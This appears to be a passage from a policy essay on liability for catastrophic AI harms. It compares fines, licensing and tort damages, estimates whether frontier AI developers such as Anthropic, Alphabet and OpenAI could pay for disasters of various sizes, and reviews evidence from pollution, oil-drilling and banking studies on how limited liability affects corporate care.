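Governments often enforce safety rules with fines, but a company can pay a fine only out of what it has. After a $1,000bn catastrophe, the company with $100bn already owes more than it owns. A $50bn fine would cost its owners nothing more and would compete with victims' claims on the company's money.

Fines work better before a disaster, while the company still has its $100bn. In the example, taking the ideal amount of care raises the company's expected costs from $2bn to about $7.4bn, because it spends $6.9bn and still faces a small chance of losing everything. It will comply only if it expects to pay more than $5.4bn in fines for breaking the rule. A fine of $6bn is enough if the regulator catches every violation. If the regulator catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed $54bn. At one in twenty-five, it has to be about $136bn, which the company cannot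 pay. California's maximum fine of $1m per violation would barely affect this decision.

### Licences, inspections and orders to stop

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases certain models, and if refused, it loses the earnings it hoped to make. In the earlier release example, owners with $100bn to lose expected to gain $42.5bn from a release that would cost society $52.5bn on average. A regulator could prevent that release by refusing a licence, without having to collect a fine. The refusal would be equally effective whether the company had $1bn or $1,000bn.

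Under a negligence rule, a careful company can still profit from projects that do society more harm than good. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence can reject those projects.

Inspections let officials check a company's precautions before anyone is hurt, and they make smaller fines effective by raising the chance of catching violations. If inspectors find a serious problem, officials can order the company to suspend training or take a model off the market until it fixes the problem. The company loses revenue while the order lasts, even if it could pay little in damages.

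A company's wealth still affects how well safety rules work. A rich company can afford precautions that a poor one cannot, and a company close to collapse may ignore an order, so the state needs another way to enforce it, such as prosecuting the people responsible. The rules also have to apply early enough. A licence that covers only release comes too late if a computer worm escapes during testing, and an order to stop does little once thousands of people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

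### What regulators could get wrong

Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers in choosing safeguards and preventing catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers to know much more than the officials supervising them, and they warn that rules may not keep up with the technology. Courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for anyone to update a rule. Companies may also find it easier to influence one central agency than many courts in different states, although industries have long lobbied legislatures to weaken tort law too. The courts' flexibility helps less in a catastrophe, because they use it only after the harm has happened.

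A company can also follow a rule without becoming much safer. Suppose a developer spends the required $6.9bn, but half goes on reports and tests that satisfy inspectors without reducing the risk. The chance of catastrophe would be 1% instead of 0.5%, and the total cost to society would be $16.9bn. Under strict liability, a company with $500bn achieves the same 1% by spending only $3.5bn. A company that only has to pass an inspection may keep precautions that don't work, which it would have a reason to drop if it had to pay for its own accidents.

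Regulators can also be too strict. If a successful release would bring large benefits that the developer cannot charge for, an official who overlooks those benefits may block a model that society should want.

### Using rules and damages together

Shavell's companion model shows how liability can make up for some of a regulator's ignorance. In his numerical example, companies could cause accidents costing from $10,000 to $100,000. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and so must set one standard for everyone. Without liability, the best standard requires every company to spend about $86 on care.

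If the companies are also liable, each has $80,000, and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. Only companies whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000 need the rule to make them spend that much. The others spend more because they fear paying damages. If the companies have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to make anyone do more than the rule requires, so the best standard is $86 again.

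A frontier developer can have enough money to pay for some accidents but not for a catastrophe. Damages give it a reason to prevent the accidents it could pay for, so the rules on those can be fairly light, but preventing catastrophes has to depend mostly on rules.

Rules and damages can also strengthen each other. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaks one risks paying damages as well as a fine. Following the rules does not normally protect a company from being sued, so it has a reason to do more than the rules require. Countries already combine rules and damages in aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production.

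Sarel is less sure that combining safety rules with lawsuits is always worthwhile. A regulator might do less because it expects lawsuits to keep companies careful. If the rules already work well, lawsuits may add legal costs and raise prices without making anyone much safer. The extra cost could also drive small developers out of the market and leave a few rich ones with more power over customers, though the rich ones would be better able to pay damages.

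Researchers also disagree about whether following the rules should protect a developer from claims. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful innovation. In some cases they would exempt a company that meets safety standards from liability, and in others they would only reduce its penalties. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that full protection would give developers little reason to improve on the official standard while knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage. If a developer could not fully pay for a catastrophe anyway, protection might do little to reduce its care beyond what the rules require. But victims would still lose whatever the developer could have paid, which is $100bn in the example.

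## Could a frontier developer pay for a catastrophe?

Several frontier developers could pay for a disaster on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but none could pay for a pandemic. The best public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. American law requires a company to describe its finances and the risks to investors in a public prospectus before such a sale. Anthropic published its prospectus in October and updated it in early November.

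### Anthropic's money and commitments

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had raised $141.1bn since its founding, so it still had most of what investors had given it. The total of cash and short-term investments was almost the same on 30 September, at $131.9bn. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts its debt at $6.2bn, all in notes that Amazon can convert into shares.

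In November, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which raised about $79bn, and planned to sell another $26bn of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total of more than $107bn in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) also includes shares that the founders sold. Anthropic receives nothing from sales by existing shareholders, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The new shares and the private sale would together bring its cash and investments to about $237bn, before subtracting bankers' fees and its spending since September.

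Anthropic has committed far more than this, about $895.4bn, to buying and leasing computing capacity, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About $447.5bn of that is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8bn within a year of 30 September. Anthropic could get out of some of these contracts. For example, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, describe a SpaceX deal that expires in 2029 but can be ended from 2027 on 90 days' notice. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5bn under its SpaceX contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But it must pay for much of the other capacity even if it doesn't use it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)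 cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518bn was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Anthropic can afford these payments while its business is growing. At the end of October its revenue was running at $81bn a year, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). If a catastrophe halved that, the company would take in about $40bn a year and owe its computing suppliers about $70bn. It would have to cover the $30bn difference, salaries and legal fees from its cash. A large tort case can take years, so unless Anthropic cancelled contracts or filed for bankruptcy, much of the $237bn could be gone before a court awarded the victims anything.

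In bankruptcy, the company could drop its computing contracts, but the suppliers could claim damages. Those claims would normally rank equally with the victims'. Suppose the victims had claims of $1,000bn and the suppliers, after renting much of the capacity to someone else, had claims of $300bn. The victims would receive about $182bn of the $237bn, or 18 cents on the dollar. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would receive all of it, or almost 24 cents on the dollar.

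Business customers might have claims too. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, for instance if a third party sues a business over something an AI model produced for it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given indemnities with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If a disaster led people to sue thousands of Anthropic's customers, Anthropic could have to cover many of those claims.

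### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1,300bn at the end of the first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The figure was $1,800bn including stock options and other rights to receive shares. Even the lower value is more than five times the company's cash and investments. Most of the difference of about $1,060bn reflects profits that investors expect later. Anthropic has barely begun to earn those profits, and it made an operating loss of $1.26bn in the first nine months of 2026.

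A catastrophe would reduce the expected profits. A government might order the company to withdraw its models, and customers might leave. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and that many customers could reduce their spending at any time. If the catastrophe destroyed four fifths of the $1,060bn, the company, including its cash, would be worth about $450bn before it paid any damages. Anthropic could try to raise more by selling new shares, but the buyers' money would go to the victims, so few people would buy until the company had settled the claims.

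Anthropic's value can also change quickly without any accident. In early October, potential buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. A month later, after a sharp fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. On the first day of trading, its value including options passed $2 trillion, then fell by roughly $300bn before the market closed. That fall was larger than all the cash and investments Anthropic had held in September.

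What remains of the business could still help compensate victims. A bankruptcy court can approve a plan that gives creditors shares in the reorganised company as well as cash. The Californian utility PG&E used such a plan in 2020 after its equipment had started several deadly wildfires. It promised a victims' trust $13.5bn, half of it in PG&E's own shares. The drawback is that the victims' compensation depends on how well the company does afterwards.

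Market value matters more for deterrence than for compensation. If Anthropic's business collapsed, its shareholders would lose $1,300bn, although the victims could collect only part of it. In the earlier model, a catastrophe cost $1,000bn, and owners with at least that much to lose had reason to take the ideal amount of care. A developer as valuable as Anthropic might therefore be careful about a disaster of that size even if it had only $237bn to pay the victims. That holds only if the owners expect a catastrophe to ruin the business. Even then, they would ignore most of the cost of a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic.

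### How the other developers compare

The comparable figures for Anthropic's main rivals are less complete. The table's figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 results and year-end share prices. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, raised $85.7bn in its June IPO, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Its market value is approximate and comes from a news aggregator, HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17*. OpenAI is private, so its value is the one it was reportedly seeking from investors.

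| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $237bn (September 2026, plus the November share sale) | $1,300bn (19 November 2026) |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $127bn (end of 2025) | About $3,800bn (end of 2025) |
| Meta | About $82bn (end of 2025) | About $1,700bn (end of 2025) |
| SpaceX, xAI's owner | $85.7bn raised in June 2026, before spending since then | About $1,950bn (November 2026) |
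| OpenAI | No published balance sheet | $1,250bn (sought in autumn 2026) |

Alphabet could probably pay the largest bill, although Anthropic has the most cash in the table. Alphabet made an operating profit of about $129bn in 2025, and Meta made about $83bn. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92bn that year on revenue of $13.07bn, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors describes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had raised about $60bn from investors by October 2025. It has grown quickly since then, but after a catastrophe it might need money from new investors to pay even a moderately large judgment.

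A company with a profitable business can eventually pay far more than the cash it holds. The oil company BP had only about $8bn in cash a few months before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at one of its wells in 2010, yet it eventually paid about $65bn. It sold about $38bn of assets, and the rest of its business kept making money. Alphabet could also pay over time if people continued to use its search engine and cloud services. An independent AI developer would find this harder, because the accident could destroy demand for the only thing it sells.

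A parent company with a large separate business helps victims only if they can collect from it. Alphabet is mainly a holding company, and its subsidiary Google runs most of the business and releases the Gemini models. If a court held Google liable, victims could collect from Google's assets without piercing the corporate veil. Collecting would be harder if the court held only a smaller research subsidiary liable. Meta's AI laboratory is a division of the listed company, so victims could seek damages from Meta directly.

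How much victims could collect from SpaceX depends on how it organises its AI business. If a separate subsidiary trains and sells the models, the corporate veil may keep victims from reaching the assets of the rocket and satellite businesses, unless SpaceX itself took part in what went wrong or chose to pay to protect its reputation. Limited liability also protects Amazon and Google as shareholders in Anthropic, and Microsoft as a part-owner of OpenAI.

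The developers also do business with one another. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1bn a month for computing once all the promised capacity is available. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, SpaceX could lose that income, and Google could lose both a large customer and the value of its Anthropic shares. This is a problem for Friedman's proposal to make the other developers pay what the responsible one cannot, because some of them would be poorer just when they had to contribute.

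### What disasters cost

The largest AI-related payments so far have been small compared with these companies' assets. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243m over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving system. The next month, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5bn over its use of pirated books. That was $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025).

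The copyright case also shows that a claim can exceed a developer's assets without any physical disaster. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 500,000 works, the total could be from $375m to $75bn. Anthropic told the court that it might owe as much as $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, which is roughly the maximum for all seven million pirated copies it had allegedly used. Investors valued the whole company at $183bn at the time. The $1.5bn settlement was therefore a compromise between two sides that both had reason to avoid a trial, not a measure of the authors' losses.

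A software failure not caused by AI gives a better idea of what a serious accident might cost. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn, based on which companies used CrowdStrike and their likely losses while their systems were down. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the time of stranded passengers. CrowdStrike had about $4bn in cash at the time, but its contracts limited what it owed most of its customers, so it had to pay far less than the full loss.

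BP's $65bn is what the company paid for clean-up, compensation and fines. The fines may have been larger or smaller than the harm they punished, and the total leaves out losses that nobody could claim for. The $125bn estimate for Hurricane Katrina instead covers damage to buildings, businesses and public property, whoever paid for it. That figure is in 2005 prices, equivalent to around $200bn today, and excludes the loss of more than 1,000 lives.

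Governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths by estimating how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, often by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7m to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $13.7m for 2024. At that value, an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1.37 trillion of harm, even if it damaged no property.

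Instead of using this method, courts usually base awards to families on lost income and support, plus something for grief or suffering where state law allows it. The federal fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks paid an average of about $2.1m for each death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $210bn, less than a sixth of the official value. Even a developer that could pay every award in full would therefore bear much less than the full cost of the harm, which would weaken its incentive to be careful.

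The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that the coronavirus pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, assuming that it would be mostly over within a year. Lost economic output made up $7.6 trillion of this. They valued 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion, and lasting damage to survivors' health at $2.6 trillion. The remaining $1.6 trillion was for anxiety and depression. More than a million Americans eventually died, but the economy recovered faster than forecasters had expected, so the true total could be higher or lower. Victims of a similar AI-assisted pandemic could not recover much of the lost output in court, because tort law rarely covers purely financial losses.

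The table compares these costs with what the five developers have. Its last column leaves out other creditors' claims, so it overstates how much the developers could pay.

| Harm | Cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot verdict | $0.24bn | All five |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn | All five |
| CrowdStrike outage | At least $5.4bn | Probably all five |
| Deepwater Horizon | About $65bn | Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta from cash; SpaceX if it still has most of what it raised in June |
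| Hurricane Katrina, at today's prices | About $200bn | Anthropic from cash; Alphabet and Meta over a few years |
| 100,000 deaths, at the September 11 fund's average | $210bn | Anthropic from cash, but only just; Alphabet and Meta over a few years |
| 100,000 deaths, at the official value | $1,370bn | None from cash; Alphabet only with more than ten years of profits |
| Coronavirus pandemic in the United States | $16,000bn | None |

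OpenAI might be able to pay for something like Deepwater Horizon with new investors' money, but it has published too little for outsiders to be sure. Combining the developers' resources would not help much with the largest disasters. Without OpenAI, the cash in the earlier table totals about $530bn, or about 3% of a $16 trillion loss.

Developers could cover more of these losses now than they could a few years ago. When Anthropic settled the copyright case in 2025, it had just raised $13bn, and a disaster like Deepwater Horizon would have bankrupted it. It could now pay for several. But a developer's ability to cause harm may grow with its wealth, and a smaller company could train or copy a dangerous model with far less money.

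### How much of the loss insurance would cover

Insurance would add very little. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon. People familiar with the policy disagreed about its size, but the highest figure they gave was $300m, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). That would cover a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's, or 0.03% of a $1,000bn catastrophe. OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

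The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that both companies were also considering self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Unlike buying a policy, this doesn't add an insurer's money to what victims can collect, because the company is only setting aside money it already has. Such a fund would protect victims better if the company put it in a trust that lenders and suppliers could not collect from. Anthropic has already had to use its own money for part of the copyright settlement because its insurance did not cover the whole cost.

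Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly list many risks before selling shares. They have good reason to, because investors may sue over a risk they omit. The warning is therefore weak evidence that such a catastrophe is likely, but its claim about insurers is plausible. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $715bn of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to Aon. A single $1,000bn loss would exceed that, and reinsurers also need the money for hurricanes, earthquakes and their other risks.

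Smaller AI losses may become easier to insure. Insurers are adding exclusions for AI to their ordinary policies and have begun to sell separate AI cover, according to the National Law Review, which compares this to the early years of cyber insurance. But Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all.

### Who paid for Fukushima

When a company cannot pay for a disaster, a government may keep it in business. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and without proof of carelessness. But it required TEPCO to arrange only ¥120bn of cover for the plant, about $1.5bn at the time.

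In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160bn. This includes compensation, removing contaminated soil and dismantling the reactors. TEPCO's shares had been worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident, so the cost was almost seven times the company's market value.

Japan's government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy because the company supplied electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region, and because its bondholders would have had a claim on its assets ahead of the victims. In 2011, parliament created a public fund, financed by government bonds, that gives TEPCO money to compensate victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the fund through yearly contributions over several decades. The other operators can pass their contributions on to customers, so people in Osaka help pay for a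 disaster caused by Tokyo's electricity company. Taxpayers cover the interest on the bonds.

The government also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in 2012 and received just over half of the shareholders' votes. It hopes to recover about ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling its shares, which would require a large rise in the share price. Existing shareholders kept their shares, although the price fell by more than 90%. TEPCO paid its bondholders in full, so the arrangement protected its lenders as well as the accident's victims.

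A government would find it harder to rescue an AI developer in this way. TEPCO's customers could not easily switch to another supplier when the fund was set up, so the company could keep earning money to repay it. An AI developer's customers could move to a competitor within days. The government might also be unwilling to keep a company running after its models had killed thousands of people, though it might have no choice if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on those models. The United States has no fund like Japan's for AI disasters, so Congress would have to decide afterwards whether to pay the victims, as it did after the attacks of 11 September.

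## What other industries show about capped losses

TEPCO's shareholders lost far less than the Fukushima disaster cost, but a single accident cannot show whether they would have insisted on better tsunami protection if they had had more to lose. To test that kind of claim, economists look for a law that changed how much some owners or managers could lose but did not affect others. If the two groups behaved alike before the law and differently afterwards, the law is the likely reason. Several such cases come from pollution, oil drilling and banking, most of them in the United States.

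### Factories after the Bestfoods decision

The most detailed evidence comes from the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Congress passed the federal clean-up statute in 1980, after chemicals leaking from an old landfill at Love Canal in New York State forced hundreds of residents to leave. The statute makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43m on average, and some cost billions. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company.

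The statute did not define an operator, so before 1998 a parent's liability depended on where the factory was. In some regions, federal appeal courts held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or merely had the power to. In the others, a parent was liable only if the corporate veil could be pierced. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, which gave parents with factories in the first group of regions protection that those with factories elsewhere mostly had already.

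Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the reports that factories must file on each toxic chemical they release. The data cover almost 7,000 parent companies. Akey and Appel compared factories with the same parent and adjusted for nationwide changes in releases of each chemical. In the five years after the decision, subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection put an estimated 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group.

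| Factories | Estimated change in toxic waste put into the ground |
|---|---|
| All subsidiaries | 5% to 9% more |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | About 17% more |
| Subsidiaries that paid suppliers later than most | More |
| Subsidiaries that paid suppliers sooner than most | No reliable increase |
| Factories without a parent company | No detectable change |

This pattern fits the theory that companies take less care when they will not bear the whole loss. A factory without a parent gained nothing from the decision, and the parent of a financially healthy subsidiary had little reason to expect that the subsidiary would leave liabilities unpaid. The affected factories became at least 15% less likely to change their equipment or production methods in ways that reduce pollution. Higher production does not explain the increase in pollution, since output and employment hardly changed.

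Investors seem to have valued the protection. In the days after the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in the parent companies with the most factories in the affected regions did roughly 0.8% to 1.5% better than shares in the others. Share prices did not react to the ruling itself, perhaps because the judges' questions at the hearing had already made the result fairly clear.

The size of the effect on pollution is much less certain than its direction. Around 85% of the figures for ground pollution are zero. Akey and Appel took logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one pound to every figure. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that estimates from this common method have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign. The 5% to 9% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much extra waste went into the ground.

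Some of the other results don't depend on this method. Among subsidiaries of listed companies, the chance that a factory put any amount of a given chemical into the ground rose by about three percentage points. The decline in process improvements also comes from yes-or-no reports. But Akey and Appel point out that the government may have pursued nearly insolvent subsidiaries less often after the decision, because it could expect to recover less from them. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the increase.

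Research on chemical companies found a larger association. One more layer of companies in a corporate group was linked to 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence, because companies with dirtier operations may have chosen to add layers.

### Moving dangerous work to small companies

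A company can also avoid paying for harm by letting someone else do the dangerous work. Suppose a manufacturer worth $1bn needs a part made with a chemical that may give workers cancer twenty years later. If it makes the part itself, it risks the whole $1bn. If it buys the part from a contractor with $2m, the sick workers may collect no more than $2m, and the contractor may have closed long before they fall ill.

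In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that American companies were spinning off hazardous work between 1967 and 1980. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s had given companies more reason to do so. They examined how the number of small companies entering each industry varied with its hazards, and linked the new rules to substantial changes in entry in the risky industries. They concluded that such spin-offs might be a significant problem.

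Their evidence is indirect because they counted companies, not injuries. If more liability raises established producers' costs and prices, it can also make room for new small companies, including some that could pay for any harm they did.

Later research on pollution gives only partial support. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) tracked American states over time, comparing those that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste with those that did not. The study found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, even after allowing for the possibility that a state's pollution problems influenced its choice of rule. The effect varied with company size. Small companies, partly protected by bankruptcy, may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow. So strict liability can make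 an industry safer overall while leaving some of the most dangerous work to the companies least able to pay for the damage.

### A Texas rule for oil drillers

Oil and gas wells that aren't plugged after production ends can pollute the surrounding land and water. A driller with few assets can sell the oil, pay out the profits and go bankrupt before it has to pay for plugging or cleanup. From 2001, Texas required drillers to arrange private cover for environmental costs, usually by posting a bond. The driller pays a yearly premium to a bond company, which pays the state if the driller fails to plug its wells. According to the American Economic Association, premiums depended on the driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, so a careless driller with little money paid more.

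Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded. Small drillers had the most to gain from bankruptcy, so in theory they should change the most. Some left the industry, others produced less, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rest was expensive oil and gas that may have cost society more than it was worth.

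Small and large drillers differ in other ways, so something besides the bonds, such as a change in the oil price, could have affected them differently. The online appendix to Boomhower's article checks the results on departures with several other methods and looks at new companies entering. The finding is important because the rule improved conduct without changing limited liability, by making drillers pay for part of the risk in advance.

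The bonds solved only part of the problem. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* explains that a Texas driller with up to ten wells needed a bond of only $25,000. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared thirteen states and found that in eleven of them the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50bn filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year during the pandemic, leaving the state with many more wells to deal with. A small bond can make drillers more careful, especially if bond companies turn away the worst ones, but it can still leave taxpayers with most of the bill after a wave of failures.

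### Bankers and their wives' property

Researchers have also studied the people who run a company. In nineteenth-century New England, a bank president could lose some of his personal wealth if his bank failed. At one time, his creditors could also take much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage. States then passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore have very different amounts at risk, depending on whether they married before or after their state's law.

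*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared the banks these men ran between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the law had protected the most wealth.

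Age alone would not explain why the differences grew with the amount of property protected, although men who married later were probably younger and may have been bolder for that reason. Koudijs and colleagues also note that there was no deposit insurance and that these banks were too small for the government to feel obliged to rescue them, so managers could not count on a bailout. This removes a complication that affects modern banks.

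Caution could have been harmful if it stopped banks from financing worthwhile projects. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Koudijs and his co-authors tested this by checking whether about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, which required a large upfront investment. Manufacturers were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital had married before or after the law.

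This is some evidence that bankers with more to lose still funded industry. But by 1870 steam engines were a proven technology, though an expensive one, and a lender could inspect an engine and sell it if the borrower failed. Investors in an AI developer are paying for research that may produce nothing. The investment banks that turned to riskier companies after gaining limited liability may be a closer comparison.

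### Banks with double liability

Many American banks operated under double liability until the mid-1930s. The rules varied by state and by whether a bank had a state or national charter, so economists can compare banks that operated at the same time under different rules.

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, studied banks from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability rules had less volatile share prices and assets and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell. This last result is a direct test of risk-shifting, because owners have the strongest reason to gamble with other people's money when they are close to losing everything. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Akey and Appel list three studies that contradict the idea that companies in financial trouble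 take bigger gambles.

Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) compared banks in states with and without double liability. Double liability seemed to make banks take less risk, but it did not keep them stable when the whole system was in trouble. Grossman also found that banks with double liability borrowed more relative to their capital, according to a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog. This may mean only that depositors trusted these banks more, not that the banks were taking extra risk. Suppose a bank has $10m from its shareholders and $90m of deposits. If the shareholders must put in up to another $10m after a failure, the bank can lose $20m before depositors lose anything, although its published accounts show only the first $10m.

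In *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, Mitchener and Richardson (2013) studied the end, in the 1930s, of state rules that made bank owners answer for losses. They found that banks in states that had these rules borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital.

Another study, *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018), examined banks in New York and New Jersey between 1925 and 1932. Before the Depression, banks with double liability were no safer than the others, but their depositors were less likely to rush to withdraw their money. The likely reason is that although shareholders had a stronger incentive to be careful, depositors had less need to watch the bank because they could collect from shareholders.

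The largest comparison covers about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Depression. In *Shareholder liability and bank failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) matched banks of similar size in neighbouring states and found that the rate of distress was 29% higher under limited liability than under stricter liability. If 20 in every 100 banks with stricter liability got into trouble, about 26 in every 100 with limited liability would. A weaker local economy could have produced the same difference, but the difference remained when they checked for this using nationally regulated banks, which faced the same rules in every state.

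Fewer failures do not prove that the banks lent more carefully, because calmer depositors would also have kept some of them open. Together, the banking studies still give moderately strong evidence that owners with more to lose run safer companies, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in other industries.

### The cost of making shareholders liable in California

California offers the best test of the costs that defenders of limited liability predict. Until 1929, the state held shareholders liable pro rata for all of a company's debts, not just those from torts. It then phased in limited liability, finishing in 1931. If the old rule had burdened investors heavily, the share prices of Californian companies should have risen as it disappeared.

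Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no evidence that share prices rose when the state adopted limited liability. This left him with the puzzle of why the law had been changed. In *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* (2005), he asked who had benefited if shareholders had not, and his subtitle suggests that lawyers had.

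American Express is a second case, since its shareholders were under the same rule until 1965. Peter Grossman (1995), not the Grossman who studied banks, examined trading in its shares during the 1950s. Many kinds of investors traded them regularly and did not treat them as especially risky. This is evidence against the claim that shares could not trade freely without limited liability, although Easterbrook and Fischel's arguments are strongest against joint and several liability.

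There are few other cases to study. *Don't Leave Home Without It*, a paper on American Express, explains that limited liability had become normal by the time large modern corporations were common. A test of share prices can also easily miss a modest effect. California's change took about two years, including the crash of 1929, when prices moved violently for other reasons. Such a test leaves out companies that investors had declined to finance under the old rule, or that their founders had set up in another state.

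The more serious problem is that investors may have expected very few Californian companies to leave large debts unpaid. Protection against an unlikely and modest loss is worth almost nothing, so introducing it would not move share prices. In the earlier AI example, pro rata liability took $18 off every $100 of shares, which investors would almost certainly notice. California's experience therefore suggests that ordinary companies can raise money and trade their shares under pro rata liability, but it is weak evidence that a frontier developer could do so as cheaply.

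### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these studies is about AI, and nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers take less care because their losses are capped. Trout cites research by Boomhower and by Ringleb and Wiggins as evidence in his argument about insuring frontier developers, but leaves a thorough review of such studies to later work.

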